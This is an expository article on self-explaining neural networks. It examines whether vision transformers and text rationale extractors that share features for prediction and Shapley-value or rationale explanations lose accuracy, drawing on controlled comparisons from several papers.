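# Whether neural networks can predict and explain from shared features without losing accuracy

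## How one network can both predict and explain

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and returns a score for each possible label, but it does not normally return a reason. Researchers who want a reason can apply a separate procedure or a second network to a finished classifier, which gives a post-hoc explanation. Or they can build a self-explaining model, which outputs a prediction and an explanation of it in one run. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists "ante-hoc", "inherently interpretable" and "explainable-by-design" as other names for such models. Many self-explaining models compute both outputs from the same internal features. This sharing could reduce accuracy, because features that have to support an explanation might support the prediction less well.

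Much of this research uses vision transformers (ViTs). A ViT that classifies farm animals, given a photograph of a cow in a field, first cuts the picture into patches. A standard ViT divides an image of 224 by 224 pixels into a 14 by 14 grid, which makes 196 patches. It turns each patch into a list of numbers, adds one list that belongs to no patch, called the class token, and passes all 197 through a stack of layers called the backbone. Each layer contains several attention heads, small units that carry information from some patches to others. The numbers that come out of the backbone are the features. A small final module, also called a head but different from an attention head, turns the features into one kind of output, often with a single matrix multiplication. The classification head takes the class token's features and produces raw scores, called logits, for "cow", "sheep" and the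 other classes. A standard formula then converts the logits to probabilities.

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the desired ones. An ordinary classifier has only a prediction loss, while a self-explaining model usually has an explanation loss as well.

The explanation in this example is an attribution, which gives each patch a number for its contribution to the score for "cow". Ji and colleagues also describe networks that explain themselves through human-readable concepts, comparisons with stored examples, logical rules or transparent functions. For text, the explanation is often a rationale, a part of the text selected as the evidence.

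### Shapley values

It is hard to decide how much one patch contributed, because the fall in the score when that patch is hidden depends on which other patches are still visible. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members, averages the fall over every possible combination of other visible patches.

Suppose the picture has only two patches, A with the cow's head and B with grass, and let v be the probability of "cow" when the classifier is given only the patches in parentheses. Let v(A) = 0.4, v(B) = 0.2, v(A and B) = 0.9 and, for simplicity, v(none) = 0, though a real classifier would give "cow" some probability even on a blank picture. Patch A adds 0.4 on its own and 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 when B is already there. The average, 0.55, is A's Shapley value. Patch B adds 0.2 on its own and 0.5 when A is already there, so its Shapley value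 is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.9, the whole difference between the full picture and the blank one. Of that 0.9, 0.3 appears only when both patches are visible, and each patch's Shapley value includes half of it.

For a picture with d patches the value of patch i is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{S \not\ni i} \binom{d-1}{|S|}^{-1}\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big)$$

where S runs over every set of the other patches. The binomial coefficient counts the sets of each size, so each size gets the same total weight.

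The number of sets doubles with every additional patch: two patches give four sets, twenty give about a million, and 196 give about 10⁵⁹. Nobody can run a classifier that often, so people use a sample of the sets. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (Covert, Kim and Lee, 2022) found that KernelSHAP, a standard sampling method, needed more than 100,000 samples to converge when explaining a single ViT prediction. Users often settle for far fewer, typically hundreds per image according to *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (Yoshikawa, Kawashima and colleagues, 2025), and get rougher estimates.

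The alternative is to do the heavy computation once, during training. In *FastSHAP*, Jethani, Sudarshan and Covert (2021) trained a network, the explainer, to estimate all the Shapley values in a single run. Covert and colleagues adapted the idea to ViTs, hiding patches by blocking attention to them. Since a classifier may behave oddly when patches are hidden, they first trained a surrogate model to reproduce, from a partly hidden picture, the original's output on the whole one. They then trained the explainer using the surrogate.

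The explainer is trained without correct Shapley values as targets. Training draws a random set of patches and compares the sum of the explainer's numbers for that set with the gain in the surrogate's probability when the set becomes visible. The loss is the squared gap between the two. A constraint makes the numbers for all patches add up to the full difference. In the two-patch picture, this means choosing a and b to minimise (0.4 − a)² + (0.2 − b)² subject to a + b = 0.9. The gains of 0.4 and 0.2 add up to 0.3 less than the required 0.9, and splitting that shortfall equally gives a = 0.55 and b = 0.35, which are again the Shapley values.

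This explainer is a second transformer about as large as the classifier, so the explanation is still post-hoc, and a user who wants both outputs has to run two networks. Using one backbone for both tasks would avoid most of the extra computation.

### Faithfulness, insertion and deletion

An attribution can look sensible and still misrepresent how the model works. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate plausibility, how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning. If a classifier recognises cows largely by the grass under them, a map that neatly outlines the cow is plausible but unfaithful, and a faithful map would highlight the grass. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. They also warn that "inherently interpretable" is a claim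 that needs to be verified, so self-explaining models should face the same tests as post-hoc methods.

*RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) introduced the most common such tests. For the deletion score, the tester removes parts of the image, starting with those the attribution ranks most important, and plots the predicted probability against the fraction removed. A good attribution makes the probability drop sharply early on, so a smaller area under the curve is better. For the insertion score, the tester starts with a heavily blurred image and restores the parts in the same order, and a larger area is better.

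In the two-patch example, removing A and then B lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.2 to 0, which gives an area of 0.325 if straight lines join the points. Removing B first gives 0.425. A smaller area is better, so the deletion score favours the Shapley ranking. But the score depends only on the ranking, so attributing 0.89 to A and 0.01 to B would score the same as the correct 0.55 and 0.35.

The method of removing parts of an image matters too. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that a classifier may classify an oval region revealed on a plain canvas as a balloon, so they insert pixels into a blurred image instead. With ViTs, researchers may take the scores from a surrogate model that can handle missing patches, as in *Gnothi Seauton* (2024), which introduces a self-explaining design called AutoGnothi. These scores describe the original classifier only to the extent that the surrogate matches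 it.

### Three ways to connect the outputs

The simplest arrangement puts parallel heads for prediction and explanation on one backbone. The model of Yoshikawa and colleagues uses a single linear head for both, which computes the class scores from the class token's features and each patch's attributions from that patch's features. They train the backbone on α times the prediction loss plus 1 − α times the explanation loss. *Enhancing Interpretability for Vision Models via Shapley Value Optimization* (Fan, Yang and Ma, 2026) likewise adds the estimation of Shapley values to a classifier's training as an auxiliary task. *Interpretability-Aware Vision Transformer* (Qiang, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate "interpreter" whose own attention weights serve as the explanation. Training teaches the interpreter to imitate the predictor's class probabilities and brings its attention closer to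 that of the backbone's last layer.

With parallel heads, the explanation can change without changing the prediction. Replacing Qiang and colleagues' interpreter with a random one would leave every class score the same, because the predictor receives nothing from the interpreter. Changing a shared head affects both outputs, but the features beneath it can still vary in ways that change the explanation and not the prediction. In *The Explainability Illusion*, Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026) studied applying a classification head to patches without any explanation training. They proved that, for a one-layer toy transformer, infinitely many settings of the weights give identical, optimal class scores. Under some of these settings the object's patches score higher than the background on average, under others they score lower, and in a limiting case the difference vanishes.

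Full-size classifiers also differ in whether they score the object above the background. Schaffer and colleagues found that the object scored higher in 98.4% of images for one standard ViT and in 1.4% for DeiT-S/16, a ViT trained by a different recipe, though both classify accurately. An explanation loss can rule out maps that score the background higher, which the prediction loss alone can't do because it is the same for both kinds of map.

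Under joint training, learning to explain can make the network's predictions better or worse, because the explanation loss changes the backbone that feeds the classification head.

A stricter design computes the prediction from the explanation. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) uses one part of a network to extract a few concepts h from the input x and another to assign each concept a relevance θ. In the basic version, the output is the sum of the products, f(x) = Σ θᵢ(x)hᵢ(x), and the explanation is the list of concepts and relevances. *SAP-ViT* (Zhang, Nejdl and Tang, 2026) similarly computes the score for a class as a constant plus one contribution from each patch's final features. *SoftCAM* (Djoumessi and Berens, 2026) rebuilds convolutional networks, an older family of image models, so that they base their predictions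 on maps of the evidence for each class.

Here the contributions in a map add up to the class score, so raising one by 0.1 raises the score by 0.1 unless another falls by the same amount. Different maps can still add up to the same score, so the prediction does not completely determine the explanation.

By the last layer of a ViT, attention has mixed information between patches, so the contribution recorded at the cow's head may come partly from the grass. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this. To trace contributions back to the image, they fix the classifier's weights and train an extra module to estimate where the information in the most heavily weighted patches came from, and they call its output approximate. The sum is therefore exact for the final features, but the map a doctor would look at comes from the extra module, which could change without affecting any prediction.

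The remaining option, used by AutoGnothi, is to attach a side network to a frozen backbone. The side network runs alongside the classifier and takes in the output of every layer, shrunk to a fraction of its original width (from 768 numbers per patch to 96, in one configuration). It then produces the Shapley estimates. Because the side network sends nothing back to the classifier, changes to the explanation cannot affect the prediction, and the explanation's faithfulness depends entirely on how well the side network has learned. This is arguably a post-hoc explainer that uses the classifier's features, although the user gets both outputs in one run.

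### What "no loss of accuracy" can mean

The common claim that a self-explaining model keeps its accuracy can mean different things. With a side network, it means that the original model's outputs are unchanged, which is true by construction. This does not show whether features trained for both prediction and explanation would predict as well, because the backbone learned only to predict.

The natural claim for joint training is that the network predicts as accurately as the same backbone trained for prediction alone. To test this, researchers have to hold the starting weights, data and amount of training fixed. Yoshikawa and colleagues' loss makes the control convenient to run, because setting α to 1 removes the explanation loss and leaves an ordinary classifier.

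Two classifiers can be equally accurate and still give different answers. If each labels 90 of 100 pictures correctly, they can differ on as many as 20 of them. This may matter a good deal to a hospital that wants explanations from a classifier it already uses. *Gnothi Seauton* invokes the paradox of Theseus's ship because, after full retraining, it is unclear whether the explanation concerns the same model.

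The strongest claim is that a self-explaining network is as accurate as the best ordinary model. A self-explaining version of a weak backbone can match that backbone's accuracy and still be far less accurate than the best classifier. The standard also rises whenever someone releases a better classifier.

### From 2018 to 2024

In 2018, most work on interpretability dealt with models that had already been trained. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola started from linear regression, whose coefficients anyone can read, and let the coefficients vary with the input. Without constraints, such a model would be nearly as powerful as any deep network and no easier to interpret, so they added a penalty that keeps the coefficients stable around each input. An adjustable weight on the penalty controls the trade-off between performance and stability. Before examining the explanations, they checked that their models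 performed about as well as ordinary counterparts.

In work on Shapley values, Covert and colleagues found it important to start the explainer from an already trained network, which let it reuse visual features learned for other tasks. Qiang and colleagues, who also worked on Shapley values, later called interpretation and prediction "distinct but interrelated tasks" and trained one feature extractor for both.

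In 2024, *Gnothi Seauton* hypothesized that prediction and explanation are intrinsically correlated in the backbone's features, and that a side network can exploit this correlation by reusing those features, whereas joint training makes the two tasks compete. Part of the evidence came from CKA, which measures how similarly two sets of features arrange the same inputs.

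## Controlled comparisons in image classifiers

*Gnothi Seauton* claims that prediction and explanation compete under joint training, based on a comparison of three ways to add Shapley-value explanations to one ViT. The jointly trained version lost 4.0% of its accuracy. Yoshikawa and colleagues later trained a different ViT on both tasks and lost almost no accuracy. Each study used one kind of backbone and varied how the explanation part was attached and trained, so differences in accuracy within either study can't come from differences between backbones.

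### AutoGnothi's two training stages

AutoGnothi trains a surrogate and then an explainer, as Covert and colleagues did. They updated every weight of a full-size transformer for each, whereas AutoGnothi trains only its side network.

In the surrogate stage, training hides a random number of patches but never the class token. The loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the surrogate's class probabilities for the masked picture and the original classifier's for the whole picture. The visible patches often don't determine the original classifier's output. Suppose they show only grass, and the original classifier gave "cow" a probability of 0.9 on half the training pictures with such grass and 0.1 on the other half. The loss is lowest when the surrogate outputs the average, 0.5.

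The explainer stage starts from the trained surrogate and replaces its classification head with a new explanation head of a few fully connected layers. When training draws its random sets of patches, it doesn't draw all sizes equally often. For a picture with d patches, the probability of drawing a set of size k is

$$P(|S| = k) \propto \frac{1}{k(d-k)}, \qquad 0 < k < d$$

With 196 patches, this weighting makes sets with one visible patch about 49 times as common as sets with 98. The exact Shapley values then minimise the expected loss, provided that the values assigned to all patches add up to the right total, which a final correction ensures. Each training step uses two images with 16 sets each and pairs every set with its complement to reduce noise in the gradient.

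AutoGnothi's side network has one small block for each layer of the backbone. In the printed formula, each block receives only a reduced version of its layer's output. In the ladder-shaped design that AutoGnothi adapts, each block also receives the previous block's output. AutoGnothi presumably does the same, since otherwise only the last block would affect the explanation.

ImageNette has 9,469 training and 3,925 validation images in ten classes. On this dataset, AutoGnothi's explainer for ViT-base, a small side network with 2.4 million trainable weights, scored 0.987 on insertion and 0.795 on deletion. The separate explainer of Covert and colleagues has 105 million trainable weights and scored 0.984 and 0.812. The results were similarly close on pet photographs and X-rays. So features that a backbone learned purely for prediction contain most of what a small network needs to estimate Shapley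 values at least as well as a full second transformer does.

AutoGnothi also saves a large amount of computation and memory. For one image, the ViT-base classifier and a separate explainer together need 74.9 billion arithmetic operations and 94.9 milliseconds, while AutoGnothi needs 34.7 billion operations and 52.9 milliseconds. It adds less than 3% to the classifier's weights. Training the explainer takes an estimated 367 megabytes of memory per image instead of 1,600, because gradients don't have to pass back through the backbone. However, these savings are relative to running two networks, and a model with both heads on one backbone would get much of the same benefit at inference.

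### Froyo and Duo

*Gnothi Seauton* compared AutoGnothi with two simpler designs on ViT-base and ImageNette. "Froyo" freezes the backbone and the classification head and trains an explanation head on top. "Duo" trains the backbone and both heads together. Both designs use the explanation head of Covert and colleagues, which consists of three extra attention layers and a fully connected layer.

Froyo kept the classifier's accuracy, as any design with a frozen backbone must, but its insertion score was 0.038 lower and its deletion score 0.141 higher, both changes for the worse. Duo lost 4.0% accuracy, which raised the number of misclassified images from about six in a thousand to roughly 46. Its insertion score was 0.041 lower and its deletion score 0.142 higher.

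Froyo's poor explanations are more likely due to the input its explanation head receives than to the head's limited number of trainable weights, which the paper blames. The head receives only the output of the last layer, whereas AutoGnothi's side network takes input from every layer. By the last layer, a network trained to classify may have discarded details about individual patches that an explainer could use. The paper's explanation is also hard to reconcile with its own figures. The full explainer of Covert and colleagues has about 19 million more weights than their surrogate because of its explanation head, so Froyo had roughly eight times as many weights to train as AutoGnothi's side network.

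Froyo's surrogate may also have put Froyo at a disadvantage, because a poor surrogate gives the explainer poor targets. According to an appendix, each design froze the same parts in every stage, so Froyo's surrogate could adapt to hidden patches only through its classification head.

*Gnothi Seauton* attributes Duo's result to conflicting gradients. The gradient of a loss gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Two gradients conflict when they point in largely opposite directions, so a step that lowers one loss raises the other. The prediction loss might fall if a certain weight grew, while the explanation loss would fall if it shrank. *Gnothi Seauton* measured the similarity of the two losses' gradients during Duo's training and found significant conflict. The same measurement was not possible for AutoGnothi or Froyo because their backbones are not trained.

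Conflicting gradients push the shared weights in different directions, but this doesn't necessarily make the trained network worse. Joint training settles where the weighted gradients of the two losses add up to zero. There, the gradients are either both zero or exactly opposed, so some conflict is normal near the end of any joint training, even when both outputs are good.

Froyo's result is a stronger reason to doubt that Duo had to lose accuracy. Both designs have the same backbone and heads, and differ only in which weights are trained. Duo could therefore have reached the same weights as Froyo, which keep the full accuracy and give explanations that score slightly better than Duo's. Its training didn't find these weights, or any others that do as well on all three measures. Duo might have reached a lower loss on the training images and then generalised worse, or its training might have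 gone badly. Either way, the 4.0% drop in accuracy came from that particular training procedure and can't be the minimum drop that sharing features requires.

### How random attributions score on ImageNette

Insertion and deletion scores on ImageNette are hard to interpret because the surrogate recognises the ten classes from very little of the image. Random attributions scored 0.958 on insertion. A perfect score would be only 0.042 higher, and AutoGnothi's was 0.030 higher. Deletion, where lower is better, leaves more room for improvement, since random attributions also scored 0.958 and AutoGnothi scored 0.795.

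If the losses reported for Froyo and Duo are relative to AutoGnothi, both designs scored about 0.95 on insertion, slightly worse than random, and 0.94 on deletion, slightly better than random. Neither, then, learned to explain much. Froyo's frozen backbone might be the reason in its case, but Duo could change every weight, and Covert and colleagues obtained good explanations from the same architecture when they trained it for explanation alone. If the two tasks were merely competing, one would expect good explanations with lower accuracy, or the reverse. Duo did worse on both, which again looks more like training that went wrong.

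The paper computes these scores using probabilities from "the corresponding surrogate model", which may mean that each design had its own surrogate. A surrogate that is less confident about partly hidden pictures lowers the whole curve, which worsens the insertion score and improves the deletion score even if the ranking of the patches stays the same.

Something like this may have happened in the paper's comparison of side-network sizes. The smallest side network, a thirty-second of the backbone's width, had by far the best deletion score (0.555) and the worst insertion score (0.952, below random). The paper concludes that a very small side network explains badly. But the two scores moved in opposite directions, so it's difficult to tell whether the explanations or the surrogate changed. The largest side network, half the backbone's width, had the best insertion score and the worst deletion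 score. The paper suggests that it interfered with the predictor's features, which a side network on a frozen backbone cannot do.

The Froyo and Duo results are from ImageNette alone, and other datasets would have given a clearer comparison. On the Oxford-IIIT Pet photographs, which cover 37 breeds, AutoGnothi scored 0.938 on insertion and 0.489 on deletion, while random attributions scored 0.864 and 0.863.

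### One fixed head for both outputs

Yoshikawa and colleagues built their self-explaining model from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained on images and their captions. One network turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other does the same for a text. Training makes the lists similar when the image and text match. CLIP can then classify images without further training. To tell cows from sheep, it compares the image's list with the lists for "a photo of a cow" and "a photo of a sheep" and picks the caption whose list is more similar.

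These text lists form the columns of a matrix W, which is the model's single linear head. Ordinary CLIP applies W only to the class token, while the self-explaining version also applies it to every patch. W stays fixed, so training changes only the backbone. The self-explaining version adds no weights to the original classifier, and the additional multiplications require almost no extra computation.

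Before joint training, the researchers trained a prediction-only classifier for each dataset and ran KernelSHAP on it, with 500 samples per image, to produce the explanation targets. The explanation loss is the squared distance between the jointly trained model's attributions for the correct class and these targets. The weight on the prediction loss, α, is 0.8 by default.

The KernelSHAP targets are noisy. When the researchers reran KernelSHAP with 500 new samples, its ten highest-ranked patches had an overlap of 0.211 with the original ten (the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either), or about three and a half shared patches. Two random choices of ten from the model's 49 patches would share about two on average.

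The tests used ten datasets, including car models, traffic signs, satellite images, textures and handwritten digits. Yoshikawa and colleagues also trained models with separate heads for prediction and explanation, to test whether a single fixed head harms either task. The separate heads started as copies of W, and both could change during training. The table gives averages over the ten datasets. The rank correlation compares the model's ordering of the patches with KernelSHAP's and ranges from −1 to 1.

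| Heads | α | Accuracy | Rank correlation | Overlap of top ten patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate, trained | 0 (explanation only) | 0.474 | 0.218 | 0.309 |
| Separate, trained | 0.1 | 0.886 | 0.211 | 0.305 |
| Separate, trained | 0.5 | 0.896 | 0.210 | 0.304 |
| Separate, trained | 0.8 | 0.901 | 0.211 | 0.306 |
| Separate, trained | 0.9 | 0.902 | 0.214 | 0.308 |
| Separate, trained | 1 (prediction only) | 0.910 | −0.146 | 0.076 |
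| Shared, fixed | 0.8 | 0.909 | 0.242 | 0.328 |
| Shared, fixed | 1 (prediction only) | 0.890 | −0.145 | 0.076 |

The rows with separate heads are the cleanest test because they differ only in the weight on each loss. Accuracy fell from 0.910 without the explanation loss to 0.901 at the default weight and 0.886 when explanation made up nine tenths of the loss. The drop at the default weight was not statistically significant, but with only ten datasets, the result is compatible with a true drop of about one percentage point.

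Explanation quality hardly depended on how much weight explanation had in the loss. A model trained with a tenth of the weight on explanation matched KernelSHAP's ranking about as well as one trained with nine tenths, and nearly as well as one trained only to explain. That small weight lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. If the two tasks were competing for the same features, each further increase in the weight should have noticeably improved the explanations.

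The model with the shared, fixed head did better than those with separate heads at every α on rank correlation and on the overlap of the top ten patches, and its accuracy was 0.909. Yoshikawa and colleagues attribute the whole gap to letting the separate heads train. Those heads begin as identical copies of W, so if they were fixed, they would stay identical and produce exactly what a single head produces. The experiment therefore supports fixing the heads, but it does not show whether a shared head that trains would beat two separate heads that train.

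### Which baseline counts

Whether joint training improved accuracy depends on which prediction-only models are the baseline. The jointly trained model was 1.9 percentage points more accurate than those with a fixed head, which average 0.890 in the paper's main results (last row of the table), but 0.1 points less accurate than those with a trainable head.

The fixed head would normally be the right control, since the self-explaining model has one too. Taken at face value, the explanation loss helped prediction when the head was fixed and slightly hurt it when the heads could train. It's possible that attributions, which mark the relevant parts of an image, give the backbone useful information beyond the labels. But the 0.890 baseline seems weak. It reaches only 0.895 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that most modern classifiers label accurately. In the same paper, a simple linear classifier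 on another network's frozen features reached 0.979 on MNIST, and a prediction-only CLIP model reached 0.9925 on a harder version in which each image contains both a digit and an item of clothing.

Raising the baseline's MNIST result to 0.99 would lift its ten-dataset average by about one percentage point, half the apparent gain of 1.9 points, so that gain may largely reflect how well the baseline was trained. An experiment with a larger CLIP backbone, ViT-L/14, supports this interpretation. Its jointly trained models averaged 0.943, only 0.3 points above the 0.940 of the prediction-only models, although its explanation targets came from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, instead of KernelSHAP. With both backbone sizes, joint training did little or no harm to accuracy, and the evidence that it helps is weak.

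Training on the explanation loss alone can still damage prediction. Yoshikawa and colleagues trained one model this way on ImageNet, setting α = 0. On the ten other datasets, it classified between 0.3% and 11% of the images correctly, while the original CLIP averaged 47.5%. The class token's features don't contribute to the explanation loss, so training on that loss alone leaves them unconstrained. In the row for α = 0.1, even a modest weight on the prediction loss appears to prevent the damage.

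### Adding explanation to a classifier by arithmetic

Precomputed attributions are expensive, so Yoshikawa and colleagues looked for a way to produce them for one dataset only. They trained CLIP twice on ImageNet, a collection of 1.28 million labelled training images, once for prediction alone and once for prediction and explanation together. Subtracting one model's weights from the other's gives what they call the explainability vector:

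$$\tau = \theta_{\text{ImageNet, both tasks}} - \theta_{\text{ImageNet, prediction only}}$$

Here θ stands for the complete list of a model's trainable weights. To make a farm-animal classifier explain itself, one adds a multiple of this vector to its weights:

$$\theta_{\text{farm, explaining}} = \theta_{\text{farm, prediction only}} + \lambda\,\tau$$

The farm classifier needs no explanation targets or further training, and the addition takes under a second. The addition works only between models that start from the same pretrained weights and keep the text-based head, because otherwise weights in the same position in the two models would not have comparable roles.

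With λ = 0.7, average accuracy over the ten datasets fell from 0.890 to 0.886. The rank correlation with KernelSHAP rose from −0.145 to 0.200, close to the 0.242 from joint training on each dataset. With ViT-L/14, accuracy fell a little more, from 0.940 to 0.928.

A larger λ reduces accuracy more. With the object dataset CIFAR10 in place of the scene dataset SUN397, the classifiers' average accuracy was 0.914 both without the vector and at λ = 0.4. It then fell to 0.911 at 0.7, 0.903 at 1.0 and 0.894 at 1.2. The explanations stopped improving at around λ = 1, so raising it further only reduced accuracy. At the default setting, accuracy fell most on the car dataset, from 0.729 to 0.702.

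The vector's origin also matters. In earlier experiments with eight smaller datasets, the researchers moved vectors between all 56 ordered pairs. The receiving classifier kept at least 90% of its accuracy in 55 of them. The exception was the car classifier with a vector from handwritten digits added, which kept 79%.

The small loss of accuracy at λ = 0.7 is limited evidence that explanation fits easily alongside prediction, because adding a random vector of the same length had nearly the same effect on accuracy. Accuracy was 0.909 with the random vector and 0.911 with the explainability vector, but the random vector did not improve the explanations. On the three datasets where the researchers compared lengths, the added vector was 2.4 to 3.0 times as long as the entire change that training for the dataset had made to CLIP, so these classifiers evidently tolerate large changes in most directions.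 The experiment does show that at least one of the many changes that barely affect prediction greatly improves agreement with KernelSHAP.

Subtracting the prediction-only model was important for accuracy. When the researchers instead added the full difference between the self-explaining ImageNet model and the original CLIP, the explanations were about as good, but accuracy fell to 0.872, and to 0.506 on cars. That difference is 2.5 times as long as the explainability vector and includes everything the model learned about classifying ImageNet. Shrinking it to the vector's length restored the accuracy but removed most of the improvement in the explanations.

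### Why joint training hurt Duo and hardly affected CLIP

The two studies differ in so many ways that neither explains the other's result. The most obvious possible reason for the difference is the weight on each loss, since weighting explanation too heavily can hurt prediction. *Gnothi Seauton* doesn't give the weights it used for Duo. In the CLIP experiments with separate heads, raising the weight on the explanation loss from zero to nine tenths lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points, less than Duo lost. This isolates the effect of the weight in those models, but the figure doesn't apply to Duo, whose losses have different formulas and therefore different sizes. Duo's weight could have been equivalent to an α far below 0.1.

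The starting point may matter more. CLIP averaged only 47.5% accuracy on the ten datasets before training, so its backbone had to change a great deal for prediction anyway, and training could produce features that suit both tasks. The ImageNette classifier was already 99.4% accurate. If Duo began from that classifier or one like it, further training could hardly improve its predictions and could easily make them worse.

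A new explanation head makes this worse, because its untrained layers send more or less arbitrary gradients into the backbone until they have learned something. Duo's explanation head has three attention layers that the classifier never had. By contrast, CLIP's text-based head already relates image features to classes, so its gradients are informative from the first step. In the comparison of fixed and trainable heads, letting the heads train lowered accuracy from 0.909 to 0.901 and made the explanations worse. The trainable heads also started from the text lists, though, so the comparison does not test the effect of starting with an untrained head.

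The training targets differ too. CLIP was trained on a precomputed attribution for each image, which was noisy but fixed. If Duo used the same explanation loss as AutoGnothi, it learned attributions from the surrogate's gains on random sets of patches that changed at every step. This would make the gradient noisier and might disturb a shared backbone more. Over many steps, though, that noise averages out to give the correct Shapley values, while the noise in a fixed KernelSHAP target remains.

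Finally, Duo's result comes from a single small dataset, while the CLIP results are averages over ten datasets. A drop of four percentage points on one of the ten would lower the average by only 0.4 points. STL10 is probably the closest match to ImageNette among them, as it also has ten classes of everyday things.

Neither study varied the starting point, the explanation head's architecture, the training target or the dataset while holding the other three fixed. An experiment that needs fairly little compute could narrow down the possible causes. It would train Froyo's explanation head first, then unfreeze the backbone and continue with a small weight on the explanation loss, lowering the weight further if accuracy drops. If accuracy stayed at 99.4% while the explanations improved, Duo's failure would seem to come from a poor choice of training procedure. If every weight large enough to improve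 the explanations also reduced accuracy, that would be much better evidence of competition between prediction and explanation than the gradients are.

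## Controlled comparisons in text models

Tao Lei, Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola introduced rationale extraction, a self-explaining design for text models, in 2016. Researchers have trained it both with separate backbones for prediction and explanation and with a single shared backbone. The shared backbone has usually given better explanations at about the same accuracy. Results are more mixed for language models that explain their answers in words, and seem to depend on whether training also preserves those answers.

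### Rationale extraction

A rationale extractor consists of two networks. The generator selects words from the full text, and the predictor predicts the label from only those words. Suppose the task is to tell whether a beer reviewer liked the aroma, and the review reads "pale gold with a thin head - smells of wet cardboard". A good generator selects "smells of wet cardboard", which is enough to predict the label.

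Training normally provides only the labels and doesn't show the generator which words matter. The two networks together minimise the prediction loss plus a penalty on the selection:

$$\Omega(M) = \lambda_1\left|\frac{1}{l}\sum_{t=1}^{l} m_t - \alpha\right| + \lambda_2\sum_{t=2}^{l}\left|m_t - m_{t-1}\right|$$

Here l is the number of words, and mₜ is 1 if the generator keeps word t and 0 otherwise. The first term keeps the rationale's length close to a chosen fraction α of the text. The second term favours unbroken phrases over scattered words.

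The two networks can reach a low loss with useless rationales, a failure researchers call degeneration. Suppose that, early in training, the generator happens to keep hyphens more often in negative reviews than in positive ones. The predictor learns that a hyphen means "negative". Keeping the hyphen in a negative review then lowers the loss, so training makes the generator do it more often. The generator has access to the whole review, and its choice of words becomes a code for the label. *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a model correctly classified a beer's aroma as negative with "-" as its entire rationale.

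### One backbone for the generator and the predictor

Liu and colleagues' remedy, Folded Rationalization, gives both networks the same backbone, a small recurrent network that reads text in both directions. The backbone first reads the whole review, and a linear head turns each word's features into a probability of keeping that word. The backbone then reads only the kept words, and a second linear head predicts the label. The two tasks therefore share weights but use different features, because the backbone runs on a different input for each. In the image models with parallel heads, a single run produces the features for both outputs.

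Liu and colleagues trace degeneration to a predictor that learns faster than the generator and so adapts to bad rationales. With separate backbones, the best rationales came from setting the predictor's learning rate to about a fifth of the generator's. A shared backbone learns at one speed for both tasks. It also has to process whole reviews, which should make it less likely to overfit to accidental patterns in the generator's selections.

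They also argue mathematically that, at a perfect optimum, a predictor with the shared backbone gives the same output for every rationale that contains only uninformative words, so such words can't encode the label. However, the derivation assumes that if an added word leaves the prediction unchanged, it also leaves the selection of the other words unchanged. That assumption can fail because different selections can lead to the same prediction, so the experiments are better evidence.

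The main experiment used six tasks, three on beer reviews and three on hotel reviews. The F1 score in the table combines the fraction of the model's selected words that human annotators also marked with the fraction of marked words that the model selected. It therefore measures plausibility, in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, more than faithfulness.

| Task | Accuracy, separate backbones | Accuracy, shared backbone | F1, separate backbones | F1, shared backbone |
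|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beer, appearance | 84.0 | 87.2 | 72.3 | 82.8 |
| Beer, aroma | 85.2 | 88.6 | 58.1 | 73.4 |
| Beer, palate | 90.0 | 89.7 | 65.5 | 67.0 |
| Hotel, location | 97.5 | 93.5 | 47.1 | 57.1 |
| Hotel, service | 97.5 | 94.5 | 33.5 | 44.8 |
| Hotel, cleanliness | 96.0 | 96.0 | 31.6 | 38.7 |

The shared backbone selected better rationales on all six tasks. Average accuracy was almost the same, at 91.7% with separate backbones and 91.6% with a shared one, but sharing raised accuracy by more than three points on two beer tasks and lowered it by three and four points on two hotel tasks.

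These accuracy figures are less precise than they look. Each hotel task has only 200 annotated test reviews, so a four-point drop in accuracy is a difference of eight reviews. The annotated beer reviews are unbalanced, with 923 positive and 13 negative for appearance. If the accuracy figures come from these reviews, a model that always predicted "positive" would score 98.6% on appearance, far above both versions.

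Some of the lost accuracy on the hotel tasks may also have occurred because the shared backbone made a shortcut harder to use. Liu and colleagues showed how this could happen in another experiment. They first trained the generator to keep or drop the first word of a review depending on the label, until this choice matched the correct label for about three quarters of the reviews. They then trained the generator and predictor together as usual. With separate backbones, the final model was 87.6% accurate on palate, but its explanations had an F1 of only 8.8. With a shared backbone, accuracy was 84.8% and F1 was 51.0.

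Liu and colleagues also varied how many layers the two networks shared. Sharing every layer gave the highest F1 at every depth they tried, from three layers to five. If selecting words and predicting labels required different features, a mixture of shared and separate layers would be expected to do best. With three layers on hotel cleanliness, F1 rose from 9.4 with nothing shared to 38.3 with everything shared, while accuracy was 97.0% in both cases.

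These comparisons isolate the effect of sharing a backbone. None of them includes an ordinary classifier that reads the whole review, so how much accuracy a model loses by predicting from a rationale remains unknown.

### Later tests of the shared backbone

Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, repeated the comparison on beer reviews with rationales of about 10%, 20% and 30% of the text. The two papers have the same first author, so this isn't an independent replication. The shared backbone had higher F1 in seven of nine settings and higher accuracy in seven, with average gains of 3.4 and 2.5 points. Results varied widely between settings; for example, with rationales of about 20%, F1 rose from 49.8 to 69.4 on aroma but fell from 58.8 to 51.7 on palate.

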